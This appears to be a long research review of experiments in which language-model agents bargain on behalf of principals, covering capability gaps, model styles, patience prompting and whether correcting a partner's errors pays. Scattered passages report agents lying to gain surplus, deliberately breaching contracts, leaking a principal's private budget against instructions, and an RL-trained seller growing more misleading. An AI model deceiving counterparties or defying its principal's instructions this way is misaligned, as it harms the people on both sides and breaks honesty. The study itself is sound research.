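As a seller, o3 held its price exceptionally well, and as a buyer it won the largest discounts. GPT-3.5 did worst overall. However, o3 closed fewer deals than average, and as a seller it earned less total profit for its principal than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Those two earned the most, 13.3 and 12 times as much as GPT-3.5, respectively.

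The choice of seller affected the discount much more than the choice of buyer did. The best and worst buyers differed by 2.6 percentage points in the discount they obtained from a GPT-3.5 seller, while the best and worst sellers differed by 14.9 points in the discount they gave a GPT-3.5 buyer.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues estimated the cost of a capability gap by comparing deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with deals in which a weaker model replaced one copy. The table covers 39 cases in which all seven pairings reached a deal.

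| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |

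These percentages understate what the weaker side loses. The 14 percent is a fall in the price, though *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes it as lost profit. The seller's cost stays the same, so its profit falls by a much larger percentage.

One of the products was a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated wholesale cost of $21,596. At the average discount between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, it would sell for about $25,350, a profit of about $3,750. At the average discount that GPT-3.5 gave DeepSeek-R1, the price would be 12 percent lower, about $22,310, and the profit would be 81 percent lower, about $715. A buyer who relies on GPT-3.5 pays only about 3 percent more for the car but loses half of the $1,650 discount that a stronger agent would have obtained.

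The exact figures deserve some caution. Deals in the 39 cases averaged $1.4 million, so expensive properties must dominate the price changes. The cases also exclude every product on which any of the seven pairings failed to agree, so they show what a weak agent costs its principal in completed deals, not across all negotiations. Zhu, Sun and colleagues also chose DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model because it had bargained well in the same experiment, so its better results are less surprising.

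Two further tests reduce the worry about circularity. First, the researchers had six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, negotiate with each other and with DeepSeek-R1. The larger versions got better prices as both buyer and seller. Second, they combined each model's results in the two roles into a single score and compared it with scores on standard tests. The correlation with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, was 0.93. The comparison included at most nine models, ranging from very weak to very strong, so the correlation would probably be lower among models of similar quality.

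### Broken budgets and overpayment

Weak agents also broke their principals' limits more often. Qwen2.5-7B went over the buyer's budget in 11.8 percent of negotiations and sold below cost in 7.9 percent. The rates were 6.3 and 5.8 percent for GPT-3.5, and 1.7 and 0.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The pattern has exceptions, since o3 overspent in 2.7 percent of negotiations and the small GPT-4o-mini in only 0.4 percent. In an example that Stanford HAI describes, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually costs $1,000, but the agent agreed to pay $900.

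Some buyers' agents paid more than the retail price, mostly when their budget was well above it. The transcripts suggest that this happened because the seller's agent asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and the buyer's agent told it, despite an instruction to keep the budget private unless necessary. The seller's agent then based its offers on that number, and the buyer's agent accepted without objecting. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid in this way.

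A generous budget led to worse prices even without overpayment. Agents with plenty to spend tended to accept the first price within their limit, and the average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the least favorable budget level than at the most favorable. A buyer may get a better price by giving the agent a limit below what they would actually pay, although too low a limit could lose them the deal.

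### The PieArena ranking

Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested newer models on business-school cases. They started with 326 models and kept 13 after dropping those that failed basic tests, such as walking away when no acceptable deal exists, so the range of ability was much narrower than in the consumer experiment. Each pair of models negotiated a job offer, a patent license and a contractor's price, playing each case 12 times, with six games in each role.

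The table gives the estimated bargaining skill of eight of the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the reference point, with a skill of zero.

| Model | All three cases | Job offer and license | Contractor's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.04 | 0.18 | −0.32 |
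| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.27 | −0.10 | −0.44 |
| o4-mini | −0.28 | −0.48 | −0.03 |
| ERNIE-4.5 | −0.36 | −0.18 | −0.55 |

The logistic formula converts the skill gaps into shares of the surplus. Without the effects of role and speaking order, GPT-5 would take about 64 percent of the surplus from ERNIE-4.5 across all three cases, and about 73 percent in price haggling. These large advantages are between the top and bottom models in the ranking. Six of the other models were statistically indistinguishable from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

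The ranking also does not closely follow general ability. When each model negotiated a job offer with a copy of itself, Gemini 3 Pro reached 95 percent of the maximum joint value and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 75 percent, so Gemini 3 Pro was much better at finding valuable deals. It was no better at claiming a share of them, and the two had almost the same skill in games against other models.

### What separates strong and weak bargainers

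Arithmetic skill does not seem to explain which models bargain better. Grok 3 calculated payoffs correctly only 15 percent of the time but came third of 13 in the cases with several issues, while OpenAI's o4-mini was correct 96 percent of the time and came last.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues also looked for behavior that predicts a larger share, using 3,270 deals from the cases with several issues. A language model that did not know which models were bargaining counted the lies in each transcript and rated how each side's conduct would affect its reputation. A side took about 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus for every additional lie per message it told relative to its opponent. A side with a better reputation rating than its opponent took less. Each effect was just under two percentage points for a typical difference between the two sides, and accuracy in arithmetic had almost no effect.

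The analysis controls for the identity of both models by comparing games in which the same model lied more or less than usual, so it can't show whether stronger models such as GPT-5 beat weaker ones such as ERNIE-4.5 by lying more. The differences between models suggest that they don't. When haggling over a price, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied more than any other model, about once every two messages, and finished second to last. GPT-5 lied a little over half as often and finished first.

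Additional software can make up for part of a capability gap. In one experiment, both models in each game had two private helpers, one to track offers and the other side's apparent preferences and one to plan the next move. In the cases with several issues, ERNIE-4.5's average share rose from 42 to 53 percent, and it climbed from twelfth place to seventh. But it stayed last in negotiations over price alone, where its estimated skill fell further behind. Tracking preferences helps an agent find trades between issues, which aren't possible when price is the only issue.

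### GPT-5 against business students

Zhu, Cui and colleagues also had students at the end of a negotiation course bargain with GPT-5. In the sale of a small property, where they negotiated only the price, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3 percent of the surplus over 68 sessions. It did significantly better than the students both with and without its private helpers.

However, the buyer's role may account for some of the 60 percent. GPT-5 was the buyer in every session, and the researchers did not pair students with students or models with models in the property case. An agent's role can matter as much as its skill, as it did in the contractor case.

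The students did better when they negotiated a job offer with several issues. They had just been coached to find trades, and they and GPT-5 each played both roles. Over 40 sessions, the students took 53.8 percent of the surplus, a lead too small to rule out chance. GPT-5 was using its helpers, and with them it was the top-ranked model in this case. Trained people could therefore match a strong agent when the negotiation covered more than price.

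### Taking more while also helping

These results don't rule out that the stronger agent also helped its partner. Zhu, Cui and colleagues measured lies, reputation, arithmetic, valid output and whether each deal beat the outside option, but they did not count corrections or reminders. Zhu, Sun and colleagues recorded when an agent broke its principal's limits, but the other side usually had no way to notice. A seller's agent, for example, doesn't know that a price is over the buyer's budget unless the buyer reveals that budget.

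The rise in joint efficiency that Zhang, Chen and colleagues found could come partly from the stronger agent helping its partner, either by finding a trade the partner missed or by keeping a confused partner on track until they reach a valid deal. The stronger agent can then claim most of the value it helped to create. If so, Davidson and colleagues would be right that strong models guide weaker ones, but wrong about which side loses out.

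Suppose the tenant's agent in the invented lease forgets about subletting, and the talks are about to fail because an agreement must cover every issue. The landlord's agent points out the omission and offers five days along with the top rent, and the tenant's agent accepts. The landlord scores 0.9 and the tenant 0.4. Measured against the Nash solution, the landlord's agent has exploited its partner, although the tenant would have scored zero without the correction.

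## The view that a model's bargaining style matters more than its strength

An agent's share of a deal may depend less on its general ability than on its habits, such as how high it opens and how quickly it concedes. Liang and Xu base this view on 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract among models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They conclude that ability governs how much value two agents create, but that the company that made each model predicts how they divide that value better than ability does.

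### The supply-contract game

A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. The two agents negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Unsold units are worthless. At these prices, the best order is 80 units when demand is high, which gives the agents an expected profit of about $2,160 to divide, and 40 when it is low, which gives them about $960. They alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

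The prompt gives each side a discount factor, which Liang and Xu call its patience, and each round after the first multiplies that side's payoff by this number. A buyer with a patience of 0.9 who earns $1,000 in round three scores $810, and one with a patience of 0.4 scores $160. Both agents receive both discount factors.

In economic theory, the more patient side gets the better deal. Suppose for a moment that demand is no secret. Let *x* be the share the buyer keeps when it proposes and *y* the share the seller keeps when it proposes. The seller will accept any offer worth at least as much as waiting a round and proposing *y* itself, which is worth δₛ*y* today. The buyer therefore offers exactly that and keeps *x* = 1 − δₛ*y*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − δ_b*x*. Solving the two equations gives

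*x* = (1 − δₛ) / (1 − δₛδ_b).

A buyer with a patience of 0.4 facing a seller with 0.9 keeps about 16 percent when it proposes. Swapping the two numbers raises its share to about 94 percent.

Hidden demand complicates this, because a buyer with high demand can gain by pretending it is low. If buyers are impatient enough to be tempted to pretend, a buyer whose demand really is low has to order fewer than 40 units to be believed. Liang and Xu built on a 2015 solution by Qi Feng and colleagues to compute what fully rational negotiators would do in each condition. The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, meaning each side's plan is the best reply to the other's, given what it can infer from the offers so far.

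Language models playing copies of themselves took 2.98 rounds on average to settle, compared with 1.25 for rational negotiators. They usually agreed on a good quantity, but at the prompted discount rates they lost about a third of the available value to delay and other losses. Sellers that made the first offer typically proposed about 60 units, midway between the two demand levels, instead of the equilibrium offer, which leads the buyer to reveal its type.

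### A stronger and a weaker model from one provider

Liang and Xu paired OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.2 with the mid-tier GPT-5-mini in 480 negotiations, with each model selling in half of them. All ended in a deal. The mixed pairs captured 96.8 percent of the available surplus, compared with 96.1 percent when each model played itself, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows the averages for each pairing.

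| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share | Buyer's profit | Seller's profit | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | $607 | $926 | 2.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | $562 | $931 | 2.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | $824 | $680 | 2.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | $655 | $777 | 2.43 |

GPT-5.2 earned more than GPT-5-mini in both roles, averaging about 59 percent of the surplus across the two. For models from one company, these results agree with the 2026 capability sweeps, in which stronger models took more.

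The size of the advantage depends on the role. Replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with GPT-5-mini cut the buyer's share from 37.9 to 35.2 percent and its profit by $45. Only $5 of that went to the seller, and the other $40 was lost because the pair agreed on slightly worse contracts. With 240 deals in each arm, the standard error of the difference in shares is probably around two points, so the drop in share could be due to chance. Replacing a GPT-5.2 seller that faced a GPT-5.2 buyer cut the seller's profit by $246, and most of that went to the buyer. The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's in the consumer purchases that Zhu, Sun and colleagues studied.

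Liang and Xu attribute GPT-5.2's advantage to its willingness to hold out, since its sales to GPT-5-mini took 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini's sales to it. But that comparison changes both the buyer and the seller. With GPT-5-mini as the buyer, a GPT-5.2 seller took 2.46 rounds and a GPT-5-mini seller took 2.43, yet GPT-5.2 earned $154 more. It must have gained mostly by asking for more or conceding less in the same number of rounds. Holding out may explain the result with GPT-5.2 as the buyer, where the GPT-5.2 seller took 0.65 rounds longer than the GPT-5-mini seller.

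### Contracts that lose money

A model's weakness is clearest when it accepts a deal it should have refused. Both agents had instructions not to accept a negative profit, but 19.2 percent of the deals between copies of baseline models lost money for at least one side, compared with 0.6 percent for mid-tier models and none for flagships.

Two models account for nearly all of these individually irrational deals. Such deals made up 36.2 percent of GPT-4o-mini's agreements and 20.0 percent of those made by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The rate was 2.9 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also a baseline model but can reason at length before answering. Reasoning may therefore matter more than tier, though the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of model age.

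Buyers overpaid in 109 of the 138 cases. A seller only has to check that the payment covers $30 a unit, while a buyer has to estimate its revenue from uncertain demand. In one case, a buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units and noted privately that this left a small profit, but its expected revenue was $2,161. In another, a seller offered 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that this covered its costs, which were $1,350.

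Liang and Xu recommend profit verification, a separate program that calculates the profit from a proposed contract and blocks the agent from accepting a loss. It needs to check only that the payment covers the quantity times the unit cost and that the buyer's expected revenue covers the payment. Each principal can run its own check without private information about the other side. The check would prevent loss-making deals but would not change how profit is split in the others, and outside a simulation its accuracy depends on the principal's forecast of demand. The experiments also don't show whether a stronger opponent would point out such a mistake, because the two models that made most of these mistakes faced only copies of themselves.

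### Flagship models from different providers

The evidence for this view comes from 1,440 negotiations among GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. All three are flagship models, and each captured at least 98 percent of the available surplus in self-play. The table combines these negotiations with the self-play results, which used the same conditions. Each entry is the buyer's share of the surplus.

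| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

When two models swapped buyer and seller roles, the buyer's share changed by 7 points for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, 11 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 18 for Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, and 17 for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The choice between two flagships can therefore matter as much as the choice between a flagship and a cheaper model from the same company.

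Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3 percent of the surplus when it sold to the other two flagships, the worst result of any flagship in either role. Liang and Xu describe Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest of the three across providers, partly because it took 66.7 percent as a buyer. But Gemini's opponents included Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, which Qwen3-Max itself could face only in self-play. Against every seller in the table, Qwen3-Max was the best buyer and GPT-5.2 the worst. As sellers they ranked in the opposite order, with GPT-5.2 roughly level with Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max far behind.

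However, Qwen3-Max's success as a buyer took more rounds of bargaining. Its purchases from GPT-5.2 took 4.1 rounds, and the two sides together kept 57 percent of the possible value after discounting. Gemini's purchases from GPT-5.2 took 3.8 rounds, and the two sides kept 63 percent. Multiplying the value kept by the buyer's share gives about the same result for both buyers. If a round of messages takes seconds and costs the firm nothing, the undiscounted shares are the better guide.

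### How stable is a style?

The models' private notes suggest where the differences come from. Gemini 3 Pro often opened by claiming 82 to 92 percent of the surplus, while GPT-5.2 wrote about fair splits and covering costs. When selling, Qwen3-Max tended to answer with a price slightly above its cost, though its notes reveal little of its reasoning.

Liang and Xu also ran the game with numerical offers only, to see whether the differences depended on language. The differences among the flagships remained. The buyer's share in self-play was 40.5 percent for GPT-5.2, 50.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 91.0 percent for Qwen3-Max, all close to the shares with messages. The smaller OpenAI models' shares did change. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 39.8 to 64.1 percent, which lifted the average for OpenAI's three models from 40 to 52 percent, above Google's 46.

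Liang and Xu report that the ordering of providers stays the same without messages, but in these averages it does so only for the flagships. Buyer shares in ordinary self-play also vary widely among Alibaba's models, from 53 percent for Qwen2.5-14B to 91 percent for Qwen3-Max. The results fit a claim about the styles of particular models better than one about whole companies.

Another test changed what the seller believed about demand. A seller who thinks high demand is likely should ask for more. As the stated chance of high demand rose from 30 to 70 percent, the buyer's share fell from 31 to 19 percent for Google's models and from 28 to 20 percent for OpenAI's. For Alibaba's models it hardly changed, from 73 to 71 percent, which looks like a habit that doesn't respond to useful information.

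The prompts may have brought out some of these habits, because they described the buyer's knowledge of demand as a private advantage and told the seller that it had an information disadvantage. A model that accepts this wording without question could sell too cheaply for that reason alone.

A fixed opponent gives a cleaner test of whether a model's bargaining style is stable. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models each play the same 1,800 price negotiations against a simulated partner. Preset rules chose the partner's offers, and a language model only put them into words. The researchers sorted the models into five styles: opening high and holding, opening high and then conceding, staying near the middle, accepting quickly, and refusing. They varied the partner's behavior in six ways, from candid to adversarial, and no model moved from one style to another. Differences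 between models were much larger than the changes in any one model's behavior.

### Prompted patience

A principal's instructions can move the split further than the choice of provider can. In the flagship contests, buyers took 80.6 percent of the surplus when the prompts made them patient (0.9) and the sellers impatient (0.4), but 46.1 percent when the numbers were reversed. The models responded in the direction theory predicts but less strongly, since rational buyers would have taken about 91 percent in the first case and 13 percent in the second.

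Liang and Xu report that patience, the buyer's demand, who proposed first and the model's tier together explained only 15 percent of the variation in the split in self-play. Patience accounted for 90 percent of that explained variation, or about 14 percent of the total. The provider was not among the factors, so these figures do not compare patience with style. Tier accounted for just 8 percent of the explained variation, but this does not show that strength hardly matters, because neither side is stronger in self-play.

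The number in the prompt need not match the principal's real cost of delay. Liang and Xu call the real cost economic patience and the number in the prompt strategic patience. They tested whether a firm could do better by giving its agent a number other than the true one while the opponent's number stayed at 0.9.

When the firm's true patience was 0.9, honest prompting was best on average for sellers with all nine models, but for buyers with only four. GPT-5-mini buyers earned $234 more with a stated patience of 0.7 than with honest prompting, and GPT-4o-mini buyers earned $278 more. When the true patience was 0.7, sellers did better with a stated patience of 0.9 in seven of the nine cases.

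These gains probably overstate what a firm could achieve. The researchers picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, so that setting could never look worse than the honest one, even by chance. More importantly, the opponent's prompt stated the firm's chosen number as a fact. In a real negotiation, a supplier's agent would have to infer the number from the buyer's messages and offers, or trust the buyer's claim. The firm would also have to know which way to adjust the number, which varied with the model, the role and the true cost of delay.

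### Choosing a model for its likely opponent

If styles interact, the best model to deploy depends on the model it bargains with. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this argument in *GLEE*. They ran more than 80,000 games among 13 models from 2024 and early 2025. In some games the players divided a sum of money that could shrink with delay, in others they haggled over one product, and in the rest a seller tried to persuade a buyer that a product was good.

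No model was best on every measure. In the division game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at replying to an opening offer. Mistral Large earned the most as an opener against it, but ranked 11th of 13 openers overall. OpenAI's o3-mini was by far the worst opener but third best in the replying role.

Shapira and colleagues then treated the choice of model as a game in which each principal picks a model, knowing the kind of negotiation but not its details. They looked for pairs of choices where neither principal would gain by switching alone. The division game had one such pair, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet opening and Claude 3.7 Sonnet replying. The price game had two, Gemini 2.0 Flash selling to Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B selling to Grok 2. A seller in the price game therefore had to guess which model the buyer would use before choosing one.

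The particular pairs are mostly of historical interest now, and many rest on small differences in score. Twelve of the 13 models scored within three points of one another as openers in the division game, with a margin of error of 0.7 points each, so Mistral Large could easily have ranked several places higher. The result for o3-mini is firmer because it scored more than five points below the next-worst opener.

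### Is style part of strength?

A defender of the capability view can reply that a good bargaining style is a skill, and that stronger bargainers have more of it. The contests among flagships partly support this. Averaged over both role assignments, Gemini 3 Pro took 55.7 percent of the surplus against GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 took 53.7 percent against Qwen3-Max. If each model had a single level of skill, the two leads should roughly add up, giving Gemini about 59.3 percent against Qwen3-Max, and it took 58.9 percent. Zhu and colleagues make the same assumption in *PieArena* when they estimate a single skill score for each model.

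GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, also did worst against Zhang and colleagues' fixed partner. It obtained 19 percent of the available surplus, while a simple rule that closed 30 percent of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer obtained 39 percent.

But a single skill score averages over roles, and few principals need that average. A procurement department, which always buys, would do best with Qwen3-Max if delay did it little harm, while its suppliers should avoid that model above all others. A single score also doesn't show how much a model's rank can change between kinds of negotiation, as Claude Opus 4.5's did in *PieArena*.

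Bargaining skill also doesn't closely follow general ability. When every model bargained with the same simulated partner, Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B obtained 64.0 percent of the surplus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 obtained 60.6 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 69.4 percent and its successor, Opus 4.7, obtained 66.0 percent. The margins of error are about 1.4 points each, so the less capable model's lead in each pair doesn't look like noise.

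Another of Liang and Xu's results is less convincing. When they raised the retail price to $120, GPT-4o-mini buyers earned an average of $2,782, even counting failed and loss-making deals, while GPT-5.2 buyers earned $2,059. They infer that a more capable buyer does not necessarily earn more. But each buyer faced a seller running the same model, so GPT-4o-mini may have had an easier seller to bargain with.

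How much style matters seems to depend on the size of the capability gap. All the models Zhang and colleagues tested except GPT-4o-mini obtained between 52 and 69 percent of the surplus, and within that range the newer or larger model often did worse. GPT-4o-mini was more than 30 percentage points below the lowest of them and failed in a more basic way, closing only about half of the possible deals.

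## Whether correcting a partner's errors pays

GPT-4o-mini closed only about half of the possible deals against a fixed opponent, so an agent that bargains with such a partner can lose a lot from the partner's mistakes. The agent can also gain, because some mistakes give it better terms. Whether correcting a mistake benefits the agent depends largely on whom the mistake hurts.

| Error by the weaker agent | Who loses | What a correction does |
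|---|---|---|
| A malformed offer, a broken promise or a plan that cannot work | Both sides, because there is no deal | Makes a deal possible |
| Accepting a deal that is worse than no deal | The weaker side, while the stronger side usually profits | Gives up the stronger side's profit |
| A false claim, or a misreading of what the stronger side needs | The stronger side, and sometimes both | Recovers value for the stronger side |

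### The break-even rule

An agent can correct a partner's error without lowering its own payoff. For example, pointing out that an offer omits the subletting days does not change the rent. But an agent trying to keep a confused partner in the talks may also settle for less, reveal what it wants, or spend its messages on procedure instead of price. The payoff identity, which multiplies the agreement rate by the agreed-only payoff, shows how large a drop in agreed-only payoff a higher agreement rate can offset.

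Let *p*₀ be the agreement rate without help and *s*₀ the agent's average share of the points in the deals it closes. With help, these become *p*₁ and *s*₁. Help pays when

*p*₁ × *s*₁ > *p*₀ × *s*₀, or equivalently *s*₁ / *s*₀ > *p*₀ / *p*₁.

If help raises the agreement rate from 0.40 to 0.60, the ratio on the right is two thirds, so the agent's share can fall by up to a third. An agent that took 0.60 of the points could take 0.40 and still earn 0.24 on average. If the two shares add up to one, the partner's average payoff would rise from 0.16 to 0.36, so at the break-even point the partner receives the entire benefit of the extra deals.

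When most talks already succeed, an agent can justify giving up only a small part of its share to close more deals. Raising the agreement rate from 0.80 to 0.90 justifies giving up at most 11 percent of that share. In the 2024 single-issue rental games, GPT-4 closed fewer deals with other models than with itself, so any concessions it made to them were not worthwhile by this test.

The rule also assumes that failure is worth nothing. If the principal has another offer worth 0.30, only the gain above 0.30 counts. A payoff of 0.60 is then a gain of 0.30. Under the rule, that gain can fall by a third, to 0.20, so the agent should not accept less than 0.50.

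The agent gives up much less by helping if it concedes only where a deal would otherwise fail. Suppose it holds its price in the 40 negotiations out of 100 that would have closed anyway and concedes only in the 20 it rescues. Even if it earns just 0.10 in each of those 20, its average payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.26. But it is hard to tell the two groups apart during the talks.

In the consumer purchases that Zhu and colleagues studied, GPT-4o-mini earned the highest profit rate per sale as a seller but closed few sales. GPT-3.5 and the two small Qwen2.5 models closed more sales but conceded too much and made thin margins. All four earned less in total than GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which balanced sales and margins better.

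### Errors that block a deal

When an error would end the talks without a deal, correcting it creates value that both sides can share. Malformed offers are the simplest case, but software can now repair most of them without the partner's help. In the shared-pool game of Yao and colleagues, the program asked an agent to retry an invalid order up to three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash each made fewer than 0.08 such errors per round and always recovered.

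Plans that cannot work are harder to catch automatically. In this game, such a plan leads to an overdraw, meaning the two orders together exceed the pool, which typically holds ten wood, ten stone and six gold. Yao and colleagues kept only scenarios that each model could solve alone with full information, so the failures come from the interaction, not from an inability to work out a good plan.

The researchers measured conflict by the ratio of the best possible joint reward to the sum of what each agent could earn if it had the pool to itself. The ratio is about 0.5 under strong conflict, 0.8 under mild conflict and 1.0 when the goals are fully compatible. The table gives the results for strong and mild conflict.

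| Pair | Overdraws, strong conflict | Joint efficiency, strong conflict | Overdraws, mild conflict | Joint efficiency, mild conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 22.7% | 68.2% | 9.4% | 85.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 30.0% | 63.7% | 14.4% | 79.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 38.8% | 56.8% | 32.5% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 mini with Qwen 3.5 Flash | 16.9% | 74.0% | 13.8% | 77.4% |
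| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Qwen 3.5 Flash | 29.4% | 63.8% | 16.9% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 mini | 10.6% | 79.8% | 5.0% | 89.7% |

Under strong conflict, the pair of GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash did better than two copies of GPT-5 mini, almost entirely because it overdrew less often. In rounds without an overdraw, both pairs obtained close to 89 percent of the best possible reward. Under mild conflict, the mixed pair did worse than two copies of GPT-5 mini (77.4 versus 85.6 percent) because it overdrew more often and earned less in successful rounds.

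These results are joint, but we can work out what share of the pair's reward GPT-5 mini would need to do as well with the weaker partner as with a copy of itself. Two copies split their reward evenly on average, so each gets about 34 percent of the maximum under strong conflict. With Qwen 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini would match that by taking 46 percent of the pair's reward, slightly less than half. Under mild conflict, it would need 55 percent.

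The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of correction, because no version of the game let the agents talk but not correct each other. In a test that comes closer, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash full descriptions of each other's projects before they began, which removed most of the mistakes that a partner could have corrected by explaining its needs. The share of rounds in which the two agents held incompatible beliefs about the task fell from 37.5 to 1.0 percent. Across all levels of conflict, overdraws fell from 12.3 to 8.1 percent and joint efficiency rose from 79.6 to 85.3 percent. By the break-even rule, an agent could give up about 7 percent of its share in return for that efficiency gain and be no worse off.

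Correction during the game also seems to go with better outcomes, although the evidence is weaker. The language model that labeled the transcripts marked a misunderstanding as successfully repaired in 29.5 percent of the rounds that reached the best joint reward and in 0.9 percent of the rounds with an overdraw. But the label applies only when the partner accepts the correction, so failed attempts to prevent an overdraw do not count.

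### Broken promises

With full information, the share of rounds in which an agent broke a public commitment fell only from 14.8 to 13.8 percent. Across the main experiment, an agent broke such a commitment in 41.7 percent of the rounds with an overdraw and 7.4 percent of the best rounds.

Some of these look like simple forgetting. In one round, an agent proposed to take two stone and eight wood and leave the rest of both to GPT-5 mini, which accepted. Before ordering, the agent worked out a new plan from scratch in its private notes, without mentioning its own proposal, and then ordered all ten wood. Both sides got nothing. GPT-5 mini might have prevented this, at no loss to itself, by asking the agent to restate the agreed quantities just before ordering.

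In other cases, the partner is tempted to take more than it agreed to. Qwen 3.5 Flash proposed to take six stone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed and placed its order. Qwen then announced that it would take all ten so that it could run its best project three times. It told Claude to use the remaining stone, although there was none. Claude had already submitted its order and could not respond. Reminding Qwen of its promise might not have worked, but pointing out that the new plan would leave it with zero might have.

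When an agent breaks a commitment on purpose, its partner has no misunderstanding to correct. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models acted as customers and suppliers under written contracts. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classified 93.6 percent of the customers' breaches and 55.6 percent of the suppliers' as deliberate. Breaches stayed common even when the contracts became much easier to fulfill. The models protected themselves by responding in kind in at least 89.5 percent of the games where the other side broke the contract first. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the suppliers that earned more by breaking contracts, so the stronger model is not necessarily the one that needs to remind its partner of the terms.

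In repeated dealings, a partner can learn from a failed round without being corrected. After an overdraw in the shared-pool game, the agents repeated the same orders only 0.6 percent of the time, and 83.3 percent of the following rounds produced a reward. A stronger agent that fails to prevent an error may therefore lose only one round's payoff, whereas in a single negotiation it has no later round in which to recover.

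### Errors that cost only the partner

Correcting a partner that is about to accept a loss usually means giving money away. In the game where the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer will pay up to 60, the buyer gains 25 if a confused seller accepts 35. If the buyer points out the mistake and they settle at 50, the buyer gains 10. The correction costs the buyer's principal 15 and does not increase the total gain, because the trade happens either way.

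The error destroys value when no deal should take place. Suppose the buyer's limit is only 38. A sale at 35 earns the buyer 3 and costs the seller 5, so the two together would be better off if the buyer corrected the error, but the buyer would lose its 3. The buyer does better for itself by staying silent in both cases, though whether an agent owes its principal that silence is a separate question.

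Repeated dealings could make correcting a partner's errors more worthwhile if partners returned the favor, but there is little sign of this in the shared-pool game. When the scenario stayed the same, the higher reward switched from one agent to the other between rounds only 16.3 percent of the time. It alternated through all four rounds in just 2.2 percent of games.

An agent that learns from its payoffs can learn to exploit such errors. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had agents bargain over groceries and other cheap goods, and trained the small Qwen3-8B model to earn as much as possible as a seller. The buyer was an untrained copy that knew its own price limit. With one of the two training methods, the average price ended up above that limit, so the buyer lost money on the average deal. The seller's messages also became more misleading, by up to 0.72 points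 on a five-level honesty scale scored by another model.

Here the capability gap came entirely from training, and the reward gave the seller no reason to warn its partner. In a related experiment, one model was trained to play both sides against itself. In one condition, exploitation raised the seller's price in completed deals by 0.21 of the surplus. The seller's payoff over all negotiations also rose, but by only 0.15, because fewer negotiations ended in a deal.

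### When a safeguard blocks losing deals

The incentive changes if the rules block losing deals. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, ran price negotiations among ten recent models under such a rule. Each seller had a private cost and each buyer a private value, and there was always a price that would benefit both. The agents had two, four or six messages to find one. If an agent tried to accept an offer that would leave it worse off than no deal, the program blocked the trade and both got zero.

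Claude Sonnet 5, bargaining with a copy of itself, made 13 such attempts. It made eight in the 90 negotiations where each side knew only its own number, five in the 90 where both also knew that a profitable price existed, and none in the 90 where both knew the exact cost and value. In 11 of the 13 cases, the model concluded in its private reasoning that it should reject the offer, but accepted it anyway. In the other two, it wrongly concluded that the offer was profitable.

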